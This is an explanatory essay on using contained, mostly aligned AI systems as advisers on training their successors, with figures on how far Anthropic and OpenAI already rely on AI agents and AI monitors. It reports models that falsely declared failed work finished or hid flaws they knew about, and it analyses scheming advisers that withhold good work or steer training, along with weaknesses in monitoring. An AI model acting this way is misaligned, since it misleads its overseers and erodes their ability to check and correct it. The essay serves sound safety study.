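# Using a contained, mostly aligned AI to help decide what to do next

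## What it means to ask a contained AI for advice

A contained AI adviser is an AI system that works under restrictions and helps people with decisions they still make themselves. Some AI developers and safety researchers propose using their most capable models this way on high-stakes work, above all on making the next generation of AI systems safe. These models work fast and may already do parts of the job better than the people who run them, but nobody can yet show that the models deserve trust. The developer therefore limits what the model can access or change, reviews what it produces, and does not treat its recommendations as binding. Some researchers would instead trust a good enough AI outright, some would build only from narrow parts that carry mathematical proofs, and some would slow AI development down.

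### One round of advice

Suppose a company has a capable model that it does not fully trust. The company wants to know whether to train a more capable successor, and if so, how.

Staff give the model the question, along with results from earlier training runs, records of past misbehaviour and the budget. The model might suggest training now with the current method, training with a different way of grading the successor's work, or waiting until the company understands some oddity in the present model. For each option, it proposes tests that should give early warning of problems. Staff then check what they can before people decide what to do. They can rerun an experiment, look for bugs in the code and see whether a predicted result turns up. It is much harder to check whether the tests cover the situations that matter, or whether a clean result on a small model is good evidence about a large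 one.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, distinguishes two parts of the question, direction-setting and authorisation. Direction-setting means choosing the research questions and experiments, and authorisation means approving steps whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse. "How should we train it?" is mostly direction-setting, while "Should we train it?" is authorisation. As of November 2026, people at the leading companies still held the power to authorise.

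Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have written the same situation down more formally. In the version that Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, set out, the models form a numbered sequence. Copies of Agent N work with human researchers on how to align Agent N+1, and the work ends in an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of

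P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence).

If the estimate is good enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the assessment of Agent N+1 therefore also has to estimate whether people will be able to judge its research well enough to get the next assessment right. Their plan starts with an Agent 0 that is not scheming. A company that cannot establish that its current model isn't scheming has a reason to contain it.

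### The basic terms

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system tries to do what its developers intend. A well-aligned model can still be wrong, because the definition covers only what it tries to do. Journalists often use the word more broadly. Fortune (2026), for example, describes misalignment as behaviour that diverges from what a model's designers or users want, which would include mistakes.

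A mostly aligned model does what its developers intend in nearly all observed cases, but nobody can rule out failures that are rare or occur in untested situations. The company's model might have behaved well on a great many coding tasks. That is real evidence, but a question about its own successor is unlike most of those tasks, and the company has few past answers to such questions to score. "Mostly aligned" is also about the most a developer can responsibly say at present. Pistillo and colleagues quote leaders at the frontier companies conceding that no lab has sufficiently solved alignment.

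A contained (or "boxed") AI is one whose developer restricts its access to the world and reviews its work, so that safety does not depend on the model's good intentions alone. An AI adviser proposes, ranks or criticises options, and people make the decision. Deference means letting an AI make decisions that people don't check and couldn't easily reverse. Handoff is the gradual transfer of work, review and decisions from people to AI agents inside an AI company.

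Containment and advice are separate matters. A company could contain a model tightly and never ask its opinion, or ask advice of an almost unrestricted model. The line between advice and deference is also less clear in practice than in theory. If the model produces forty pages of argument a day and a tired committee signs the last page, the committee has made the decision in name only. Pistillo and colleagues describe how the volume and speed of AI output push reviewers towards rubber-stamping it or giving the review to another AI.

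### Three ways for advice to be bad

Say the model recommends training the successor now, and the recommendation is wrong. It could have gone wrong in three quite different ways.

One way an AI's advice can be wrong is through honest error, where the model tried to answer well and failed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, gives the example of an AI that runs a power grid and burns out a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Errors in research advice can be subtler, because every individual finding may be sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N that each give some evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming, but that all rely on the same unstated theory of how AI agents behave.

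Suppose, using invented numbers, that the successor is as likely to be scheming as not, and that each clean result is twice as likely if it is not scheming. Ten independent clean results multiply the odds against scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which lowers the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But if the shared assumption makes all ten results right or wrong together, they provide only as much evidence as one. The odds against scheming are then two to one, so the probability of scheming is still a third, even though nobody lied or was careless with any experiment.

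Plausible but shallow work is a different failure, in which the model produces something that looks like a good answer without doing what a good answer requires. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, described a good deal of it in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). When he used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on large, difficult tasks, they often stopped early and reported that they had finished, or played down problems in their work. In one case, a model ran a script to set up new machines, the script printed errors, and the model reported the job done. Greenblatt later found the machines broken and asked about it, and learned that the model had known about the failure all along. In another case, a model built a dataset of multi-step questions in which the question itself contained an intermediate answer. The model displayed a neatly formatted sample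 without comment, but spotted the flaw at once when he asked whether there were any issues.

This is one heavy user's experience, on tasks he chose partly because they strain the models. Newer models have since replaced both of the ones he used. Greenblatt gave about 70% odds that the behaviour would shrink greatly within a year on comparable tasks. He expected it to last longest on tasks where experts disagree and no program can score the result. Advising on a successor is largely that kind of task.

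Shallow work counts as misalignment under the definition above, at least when the model could have done better and was in effect aiming to look successful. It doesn't require a hidden plan. Greenblatt attributes what he saw to a jumble of habits that training had rewarded, and doubts that the models were pursuing a coherent goal or intentionally sabotaging anything. Sometimes the cause is more mundane. In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director in the chipmaker AMD's AI group, went through nearly 7,000 sessions of Anthropic's coding tool and concluded that it had become "lazy". Fortune reports that Anthropic traced the problem to several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise.

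An AI adviser might also be scheming, which means deliberately pursuing hidden goals while appearing cooperative. For example, it might recommend a training method because it expects the resulting successor to share its goals. Bowkis and colleagues count any covert, strategic pursuit of a hidden objective as scheming, whereas some earlier writers reserved the word for models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Under either definition, cheating on an isolated task does not by itself make a model a schemer.

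Scheming is the only one of these failures in which the adviser works against the people checking it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people need higher standards when evaluating a schemer's work, because their evaluation has to be robust to a wider range of threats. He adds that even perfect evaluation would not fully solve the problem, because a scheming model can withhold good work that it is capable of doing. The company could therefore reject every bad option on the list and still never see the best one.

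These cases can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Greenblatt illustrates this with a set of caricatured futures. In "Slopolis" the main problem is poor work that looks good. In "Schemeria" AIs scheme and people keep catching them. In "Lurkville" they scheme but nobody has caught them, so it looks just like "Easyland", where there is nothing to catch. But the remedies differ. Independent evidence helps with honest error, and pointed questions and better training help with shallow work, but none of these offers much assurance about a capable schemer that has anticipated them.

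If the model correctly reports that it has found no safe way to train the successor, its advice is good, even if unwelcome. Bowkis and colleagues separate this outcome from undetected error because a company that knows it has no solution can act on that knowledge.

### From complete distrust to complete deference

Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* that trusting an AI is a spectrum rather than a yes-or-no choice. At one end, people analyse every use of the AI as if it were the worst schemer its abilities allow. At the other end is full deference. He defines full deference as using and trusting the AI for everything, without keeping control, so that people would be in trouble if the AI turned out to be badly misaligned. Both trust and control can vary by degrees. For example, a company might keep safeguards that would stop a clumsy or half-hearted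 schemer but perhaps not the worst case, and defer to the AI in a few areas where checking is hard.

The position can also differ by task, and this is probably the more useful half of the idea for anyone running such a system. In the successor example the company could let the model write test code under close distrust, since staff can read the code and run it themselves. It could let the model summarise thousands of test records and reread a sample, which involves a bit more trust. When it asks whether all the evidence taken together is strong enough to go ahead, there may be nothing to rerun. Staff can form their own view and compare, or they can accept the model's. If they accept it and train the successor, they have deferred on that task, however restricted the model was while it wrote its answer. (Greenblatt has conditions under which he would defer across the board; they belong with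 the case for doing so.)

People can also stay involved without approving each step. Carlsmith describes AIs running the whole research process while people evaluate the work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. He does not count this as handing off, because human judgement still contributes to safety, though how much it contributes depends on whether people would notice a problem.

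The important difference between tasks is how well anyone can test the result. A task is hard to check when it has no reliable test of success and human judgement of the result may be systematically wrong. Some alignment work is easier to check. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), automated researchers worked on ten alignment failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and reduced such failures. The paper warns that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that people struggle to supervise. The company's question involves both kinds of work, and the "whether" part depends heavily on the kind that is hard to check.

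### Proof as a stricter kind of checking

Some tasks can be checked without relying on anyone's judgement of the finished product. This requires a specification, which states exactly what a system must or must not do, and under which assumptions. Formal verification means proving mathematically that the system meets its specification. A small program called a trusted checker can then test whether the proof is valid, even if its author was careless or scheming. A verified component is a part with a narrow task and a proof of this kind. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, on the work of the researcher known as davidad, mentions two sorts: ordinary software, and small neural networks that each serve a single purpose. The proof covers only what the specification says, and setting out the assumptions can be a large undertaking. In the scheme that *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*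 describes, people build a model of the world one physical phenomenon at a time and formally state their moral requirements alongside it. In the successor example, the company might well be able to specify and prove that a program for handling training data never alters the original files, but it would be much harder to specify that the successor will be safe to rely on.

### What containment prevents

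Containment is chiefly meant to prevent loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is. According to the report, it would require both the ability to undermine oversight and a tendency to use that ability. Containment reduces an AI's opportunities to undermine oversight, but doesn't directly change its ability or tendency to do so.

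Google DeepMind's strategy uses containment as the second of two lines of defence. Shah and colleagues want first to train an aligned model, and then to put limits on the whole system that prevent severe harm if the training failed. They compare the model to an insider whom the company does not trust. These limits are also useful when the model is an adviser, because a model that cannot alter the experiments or the records cannot tamper with the evidence people use to check its advice.

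A contained AI's advice has to leave containment to be useful, and people then act on it with their own authority. If the model recommends a flawed training method and the company adopts it, no restriction has failed, because the model stayed contained and the staff who started the training run were authorized to do so. Shah and colleagues illustrate misalignment with an AI that never escapes but gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, although it knows they are wrong.

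Containment also does little to improve the model's advice. It can't correct an assumption that the model and its reviewers share, make the model think harder about a question where a superficial answer will pass, or force a scheming model to offer its best idea. Greenblatt doubts that approaches based mostly on control could support full deference, the far end of his scale, because the AI would then be doing crucial work that is extremely hard to check, such as working out the overall strategy for handling AI risk. An AI asked whether to build its successor is already doing a small part of that work, and the company needs a reason other than containment to believe its answer.

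## How far AI companies already rely on AI for their decisions

By the autumn of 2026, AI agents did most of the hands-on work of AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and AI monitors did most of the checking. People still set the overall direction and approved the consequential steps. This picture comes from Apollo Research's report on handoff, and the companies' own documents mostly agree. The most quoted figures count work or safety flags, but are easy to misread as counts of decisions.

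Pistillo and colleagues divide handoff into work, review and decisions. Work includes writing research code, filtering training data and supplying the reward signal that shapes a model during training. Review covers watching agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their plans and results. Decisions are the direction-setting and authorisation described earlier. On their account, handoff is complete once agents have the ability and authority to do all three without human involvement.

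### Work

Engineers at Anthropic now direct Claude and review the code it writes. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. By November 2026 the share was above 90%, according to Pistillo and colleagues, who cite Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2.

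About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked that month. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday as of November 2026. These ratios don't show that the two companies use agents to the same extent, because Anthropic's covers interactive agents across the whole company and OpenAI's covers a research department.

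None of this measures how much faster the research goes. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. When the company polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Surveys of this kind are weak evidence. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an internal survey that Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report and criticised its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

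METR later assessed this itself, with unusually deep access to Anthropic. According to Pistillo and colleagues' summary, METR found that AI was probably helping Anthropic improve its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

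### The six automation levels

A better guide to reliance is how much of a task people leave to the AI. The research group Epoch AI has proposed a scale with six automation levels, which Anthropic now uses:

- AL0: no AI involvement.
- AL1 and AL2: AI assists, to a lesser or greater degree.
- AL3, "AI collaborates": agents do large chunks of the task under close human direction, and people still make the calls and put the pieces together.
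- AL4, "AI leads": agents complete most of the task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct the course and approve the output.
- AL5: the AI works fully autonomously.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applies the scale to the company's own research and development. Claude led 26% of the work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Anthropic found none at AL5. The company published these numbers on 17 September, and Campbell (2026) covered them the same day in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

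*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, describes how Anthropic produced the index. The company sampled its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks. It sorted these into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and agents carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

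Claude graded how much Claude does, which doesn't necessarily make the number wrong. The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large for grading noise to explain. But the ratings might be too high, because written records show what an agent did far better than what a researcher thought about before typing the request.

*When AI builds itself* describes an incident that illustrates work near the top of the scale, although Anthropic doesn't assign it a level. After an ordinary software upgrade, training jobs started crashing by the tens of thousands. An engineer gave Claude only a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. The engineer decided what to fix, and Claude presumably made dozens of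 small choices while fixing it.

The 26% means that people at Anthropic have stopped choosing the steps for about a quarter of the work. The report's summary takes it to mean that companies are increasingly handing off high-level decisions such as safety assessments and deployment. The definition of AL4 doesn't support that, since people still approve the output. Pistillo and colleagues are more careful in the body of the report, where they call decision-making the least advanced of the three parts and suggest in a footnote that "AI leads" plausibly means people no longer make the granular decisions within a task.

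An average can also obscure how AI-led work is distributed. Suppose a company has four research projects of equal size and reports that AI leads 25% of the work. Agents might lead a quarter of the tasks in each project, with people involved in all four. Or they might lead every task in one project and none in the others, so that people already only supervise and sign off on that project. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report levels for each category of task and flag any line of research that AI leads throughout.

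### Review

AI companies already use AI to review much of their agents' activity. Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them, according to the company's August and September 2026 disclosures. Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but it says the monitors flag one or two in every thousand. From that rate, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people review between 0.00005% and 0.0001%. They also infer from a March 2026 report that OpenAI escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' runs for review.

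Both figures are well under 0.01% at Anthropic and at most 0.01% at OpenAI, but they describe dedicated safety review. They exclude everyday checks, such as engineers reading an agent's code before merging it or researchers looking at a plot and asking for another. Nobody seems to have published how much of this everyday checking happens. The Anthropic figures also cover only the company's most-used internal platform.

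Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff have responded by building tools that show what the agents are doing, and by monitoring whole pipelines of agents at once. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they merge. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service, which skilled engineers had missed. Claude therefore often writes a change and also gives it a first review. Pistillo and colleagues note that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, and that no company has published a test of how reliably its human reviewers catch what the monitors miss.

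The small number of human reviewers matters most when something goes wrong. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If an incident at Anthropic produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing their usual 50 a week, they would need 100 weeks to review them all. People would surely work faster in an emergency, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, but perhaps not the hundred times faster needed to finish in a week.

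AI agents now generate much of the data and many of the test environments that developers use to evaluate new models, and they summarise, filter and analyse the results. If the company in the earlier example leaves the decision about how to train a successor entirely to a human committee, that committee may still see only the evidence that AI systems selected.

### Direction

People still set the higher-level research directions at the leading companies. The best outside evidence is a METR risk assessment of agents inside four frontier companies, cited in *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026). METR found no evidence that any of the four depended on agents for its research agenda or budget. The assessment appears to be METR's report on February and March 2026, which would place it before most of the growth in Anthropic's AI-led share. It could also have missed informal reliance, which is hard to see. If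 a manager asks a model which of five projects to fund and follows its advice, that reliance may not appear in any procedure.

AI agents already make many of the research decisions that remain after people set the agenda. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude-powered agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap each method closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and Anthropic describes setting the direction as the only meaningful role a human played. The result did not transfer cleanly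 to production-scale models.

Anthropic has also tested models on a smaller kind of decision, choosing the next step in a research session. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. The best model available in November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best available in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Since Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the scores are more useful for showing a trend than for comparing models with people.

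Kanke tested something closer to setting an agenda. In October 2026, six frontier models each read seven recent papers on language processing, working both alone and as a team of several instances. Each time, a model proposed five cheap experiments, forecast their results and ranked them by how worthwhile they would be to pursue. Separate agents then attempted all 415 proposals, and three AI auditors judged the outcomes. They rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. The models' top-ranked experiments matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would, but Kanke found no evidence that this ranking was better than picking the experiment the model had written down first.

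These experiments ran for at most 45 minutes on a single chip, and AI systems did the judging, so the result may not carry over to planning a year of research. Models do better when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make it run as fast as possible. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making the code about 52 times faster, whereas a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Both results fit the companies' current practice of letting agents choose experiments within a question that people have chosen.

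The computing power an AI agent controls deserves as much attention as its research agenda. An agent that can use a large amount of computing power as it sees fit is setting research direction, even if no one has formally given it that role. Without any computing power, it can only suggest a plan. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring this directly by asking companies how much computing power agents can allocate to experiments without human approval.

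### Authorisation

Final approval is the part of their decisions that companies have handed to AI least. Pistillo and colleagues find that senior people and bodies, such as chief executives, chief scientists, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and safety committees, still make the consequential go/no-go decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as of April 2025, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a deployment requires, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

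It is less clear which of these decisions the companies would refuse to hand over however capable the agents become. In a November 2026 filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it was considering whether to require human review and approval of "certain decisions", which it did not name.

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies disclose a list of non-delegable decisions, meaning those they commit to keeping in human hands. They suggest that the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence develop a common standard for such disclosures, possibly with a shared catalogue of decisions so that companies can't each define the term to suit themselves. Their candidates for the catalogue include:

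- approving a costly pre-training run, or scaling up experiments
- deploying a model, whether inside the company or to the public
- weakening the oversight of AI agents
- choosing which saved version of a model to develop further
- approving, delaying or pausing development on safety grounds
- retiring or replacing a model

Epoch AI's catalogue of research tasks includes some related choices, such as whether to commit large amounts of computing power to a project. It leaves out others that matter for safety, such as whether to monitor agents less closely.

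The proposal is a transparency measure, so a company could comply by publishing a very short list. Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report every case in which an AI made a decision reserved for humans, and to test whether the people in charge reject flawed proposals. Without these reports and tests, the list would mostly show who formally signs off on decisions.

Even a long, honest list would be incomplete, because small choices delegated to AI can settle a large one reserved for people. If agents choose which experiments to run on a new model and which results to report, the people deciding on deployment may have only one reasonable option left. A good example is the choice of which saved version to develop further, which Pistillo and colleagues sensibly include. It can look like routine engineering, but it determines which model everyone later argues about.

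### What the companies say they plan

OpenAI's published plans for training come fairly close to the advisory strategy. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out safeguards in three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxed environments, which is containment in the terms used here. When it deploys them internally, it tests their alignment and closely monitors what they do. The models are then working inside the company, so much more depends on the tests and monitoring. External deployment adds protection against misuse and against misalignment at scale.

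OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard aspirational.

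According to 卜's report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's rules require someone outside the training team to look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent, which the team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

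These rules are much like what one would want around a contained adviser, because people make the decision and someone has the job of arguing against the recommendation. The rules would help most if whoever writes the dissent had a source of evidence other than the agents that helped build the case. They would help less if that person mainly asked another copy of the same model for objections.

Anthropic has published more measurements and describes three scenarios for the future. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI does most of AI development, while people still set research directions, judge results, and work with AI to build the systems they need to verify what AI produces. This is close to the advisory strategy on a very large scale. In the third, full recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and develop their own successors. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely and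 considers the other two real possibilities. It also plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, to verify safety practices and track measures such as the automation index.

Google DeepMind's 2025 strategy, by Shah and colleagues, has much the same structure as OpenAI's plan, with two lines of defence. But Pistillo and colleagues report no DeepMind figures for code, automation levels or human review, so its practice can't be compared with that of the other two companies.

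AI companies' plans fit the advisory strategy less well over time. Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier companies expect that, between 2027 and 2028, agents will be developing their own successors without human direction or authorisation. They base this on an OpenAI post and a newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark, which is thin support for a claim about the whole industry. Still, OpenAI openly aims to build an automated AI researcher that could design new kinds of model and improve the alignment of its successors. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI also argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The two aims are compatible if people keep the power to authorise successors and understand the research well enough to use that power. An automated researcher would make that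 understanding harder to keep, because the people approving its successor would be relying on it to explain the work.

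## The case for using a contained, mostly aligned AI

The case for using AIs as safety researchers anyway starts with a shortage of human ones. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (April 2026) reports that about 100 people worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2018, when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and roughly six times as many did by 2025. AI agents now do most of the hands-on research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and if they work mainly on making models more capable, safety researchers will fall behind.

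The argument is roughly that AI, like people, can do useful safety research, and can do so before anyone can fully vouch for it, as long as people can check the work and the AI cannot cause a catastrophe in the meantime. People can use the results to build a successor that deserves more trust, and the successor can then take on more of the research. Every step can be disputed, but a large part of the argument's appeal is that it does not require the present model to be well aligned.

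### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith developed the argument in two essays in the spring of 2025. He has since joined Anthropic, though he notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that he speaks only for himself.

The first essay, *AI for AI safety* (March 2025), describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, more capable AIs speed up the research that makes AIs more capable. In the safety loop, people use the AIs they can already use safely to get better at handling the next ones. Carlsmith divides "better at handling" into three security factors:

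- **Safety progress** is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- **Risk evaluation** is the ability to track and forecast how much danger a given development involves.
- **Capability restraint** is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it.

The safety loop can therefore succeed either by helping people learn how to make AI safe at each level of capability before they reach that level, or by helping them stop building for a while.

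An adviser could contribute to all three factors. In the example of the company and its successor model, the adviser might find a better training method, or forecast the successor's behaviour so that staff can compare the forecasts with what happens. It might also help design a way for rival companies to verify each other's promises to wait. Carlsmith thinks forecasting is a notable case because forecasts can be given a clear, numerical score once the outcome is known. He also wants AI to help secure the world's software, so that a rogue AI would have less to exploit.

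This simplified picture has a single developer and a single scale of capability. A commenter on the essay objected that every developer has its own most capable system and its own limit on what it can make safe, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he knew about the simplification and had accepted it. The objection still matters, because one careful company could run its safety loop perfectly without reducing the danger from a careless competitor, unless some of the work went into restraint or into defences that others could use.

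### Useful enough to help, still safe to use

Containment comes into the argument through what Carlsmith calls the "AI for AI safety sweet spot", a range of capability in which the best AIs can radically improve the three security factors, if people manage to get that work out of them. AIs in this range also have no real option of disempowering humanity, given the measures people have taken to prevent it.

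Containment is one of those measures, so the top of the range depends on people's defences as well as on the model. A company that improves its containment can safely use a more capable model. Within the range, people can use the model before settling whether its motives are good, because bad motives alone would not be enough to cause a catastrophe. This holds only if the second condition covers the model's work as well as its direct actions. Carlsmith does include options that the research might open up, and a successor trained on sabotaged advice would be one.

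The plan is to reach this range, stay in it as long as possible and do an enormous amount of safety work there. If the world could hold AI development back for only one year in total, pausing inside the range would yield a year of research by very capable AIs, while pausing earlier would yield mostly human research. That is a reason to save the pause for later, but Carlsmith doesn't think it is decisive. Early attempts at restraint might make later ones easier, and he finds it reasonable to distrust people who want to race ahead and promise to stop just before AI becomes too dangerous.

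Above the range, the AIs could disempower humanity, and people would be relying on them to choose not to. The case for handing decisions over to AI therefore has to begin with the AIs' motives.

### The alignment MVP

The second essay sets the target that AI labour should safely perform all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Carlsmith calls AI labour that meets this target an "alignment MVP", a term he takes from Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's alignment science team. MVP is business jargon for "minimum viable product", the simplest version worth using.

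Carlsmith compares this with a plan in which people work out how to build an aligned superintelligence by themselves. He argues that if they could do that, they could also build an alignment MVP, which is no harder, and finish the job with its help. The MVP plan might also work when the humans-only plan doesn't, because people might be able to build a trustworthy researcher at their own level but not a trustworthy superintelligence.

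## The case for handing decisions over to AI

An alignment MVP would produce research much faster than people could review it, so human review would soon be the slowest part of the process. Some researchers who want to contain today's AI therefore expect containment to be temporary, and have tried to work out when people could reasonably stop checking the AI's work. A more optimistic view is that recent models are already most of the way to being trustworthy enough for that.

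### Why containment might not last

Greenblatt gives two reasons for handing decisions over to AI in his February 2026 Redwood Research essay on deference. One is that containment stops working above some level of capability, as in Carlsmith's account. (He sets aside the possibility of using weaker, trusted AIs to keep a stronger one in check.) The other is that, as AIs improve, a company that keeps people in charge of every decision falls further behind a competitor that doesn't.

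Josh Clymer, a safety researcher who made a similar case in February 2025, imagines agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day. If the company had a hundred reviewers working eight hours each, they would have 800 hours a day to check work that would take a person 40,000 hours, so they would have to review it fifty times as fast as a person could do it. Clymer considers a company to have handed over once agents do most of its AI research and human oversight has little effect on safety, regardless of its official procedures.

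So a company that never decides to defer may end up deferring anyway. Greenblatt expects companies to be tempted to deny this, because deferring to an AI sounds scarier than training a more powerful one. They might then defer wherever it makes money and neglect the areas where good AI judgement would reduce risk.

In the handover Greenblatt describes, AIs would do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors, deal with dangers from outside the company, and make the strategic decisions rather than just advise on them. People would keep control over longer-run questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth. He writes mainly about a company in a hurry, and thinks deferring to AIs is probably its best option if it can't get more time, though he doesn't argue for that in the essay. He also says that deferring in a rush is hugely risky and that more time would be much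 better.

### What the AI would have to do

In the successor example, staff would give the model a broad instruction to manage the company's transition to more powerful AI, instead of asking it how to train the next model. The model would decide whether to train a successor at all.

Greenblatt's basic requirement is that the AI is not seriously misaligned. It must not try to seize power, and it should try to stop other AIs, including those it builds, from seizing power. It must also be corrigible, by which Greenblatt means that it obeys a designated group of people, is honest with them, and does not manipulate them or obstruct their efforts to change it or shut it down.

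The AI must then be good at several jobs that are extremely hard to check. It has to align the next generation of AIs, anticipate safety problems, protect people from other developers' AIs, and judge when to advance capabilities and when to hold back. Greenblatt stresses what he calls wisdom, which includes forming sound beliefs where feedback is poor or absent. A model could be excellent at code and still lack wisdom, since people usually notice when code fails.

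Greenblatt suggests aiming for a handover about as acceptable as giving the work to a diverse group of fairly virtuous safety researchers. The AIs would have to stay that reliable across perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies, each running at 50 times human speed for months. He guesses that most of the difficulty is in getting AIs that can safely match top experts over a period such as a month. After that, the AIs could help extend the period themselves.

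Top experts disagree about nearly everything important here, so AIs that only match their judgement might not be good enough. Greenblatt is mostly unworried by this. He thinks AIs would probably be fine if their judgement were comparable to that of Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo or Nate Soares, four people in AI safety who disagree enormously. Bad choices within that range might make the project several times slower, but wouldn't greatly increase the danger if the AIs had a moderate amount of time. He adds that plans relying on human researchers have the same problem. That is a fair reply to someone who would rather leave alignment to people, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks the disagreement is a reason not to build such systems yet. Greenblatt accepts that the absolute risk might still be high.

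### Why not wait for a smarter AI

Greenblatt recommends deferring to an AI only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research, the implementation of that research, and strategy, rather than to the most capable AI available. He expects more capable AIs to be more likely to scheme and harder to oversee in training. A weaker AI also does less damage if someone steals or misuses it.

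The main argument for deferring to a smarter AI instead of a modest one is speed. Suppose a safety project would take human researchers a year, and that the modest AI works 20 times as fast as they do and the smarter one 500 times as fast. The modest AI needs about 18 days and the smarter one less than a day. But if people first need four months to make deference reasonably safe, the smarter AI saves less than three weeks out of nearly five months. On a five-year project it would save about three months, so the strength of the argument depends on how much work remains. Greenblatt accepts that starting with a smarter AI would be better if improving the AIs were slow enough, but considers this unlikely. The modest AI could also decide to hand over to a stronger one later, after much more analysis than people have time for.

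He also has a less technical reason, which is that AI companies are inclined to keep training stronger models and might put off the difficult work of preparing for deference.

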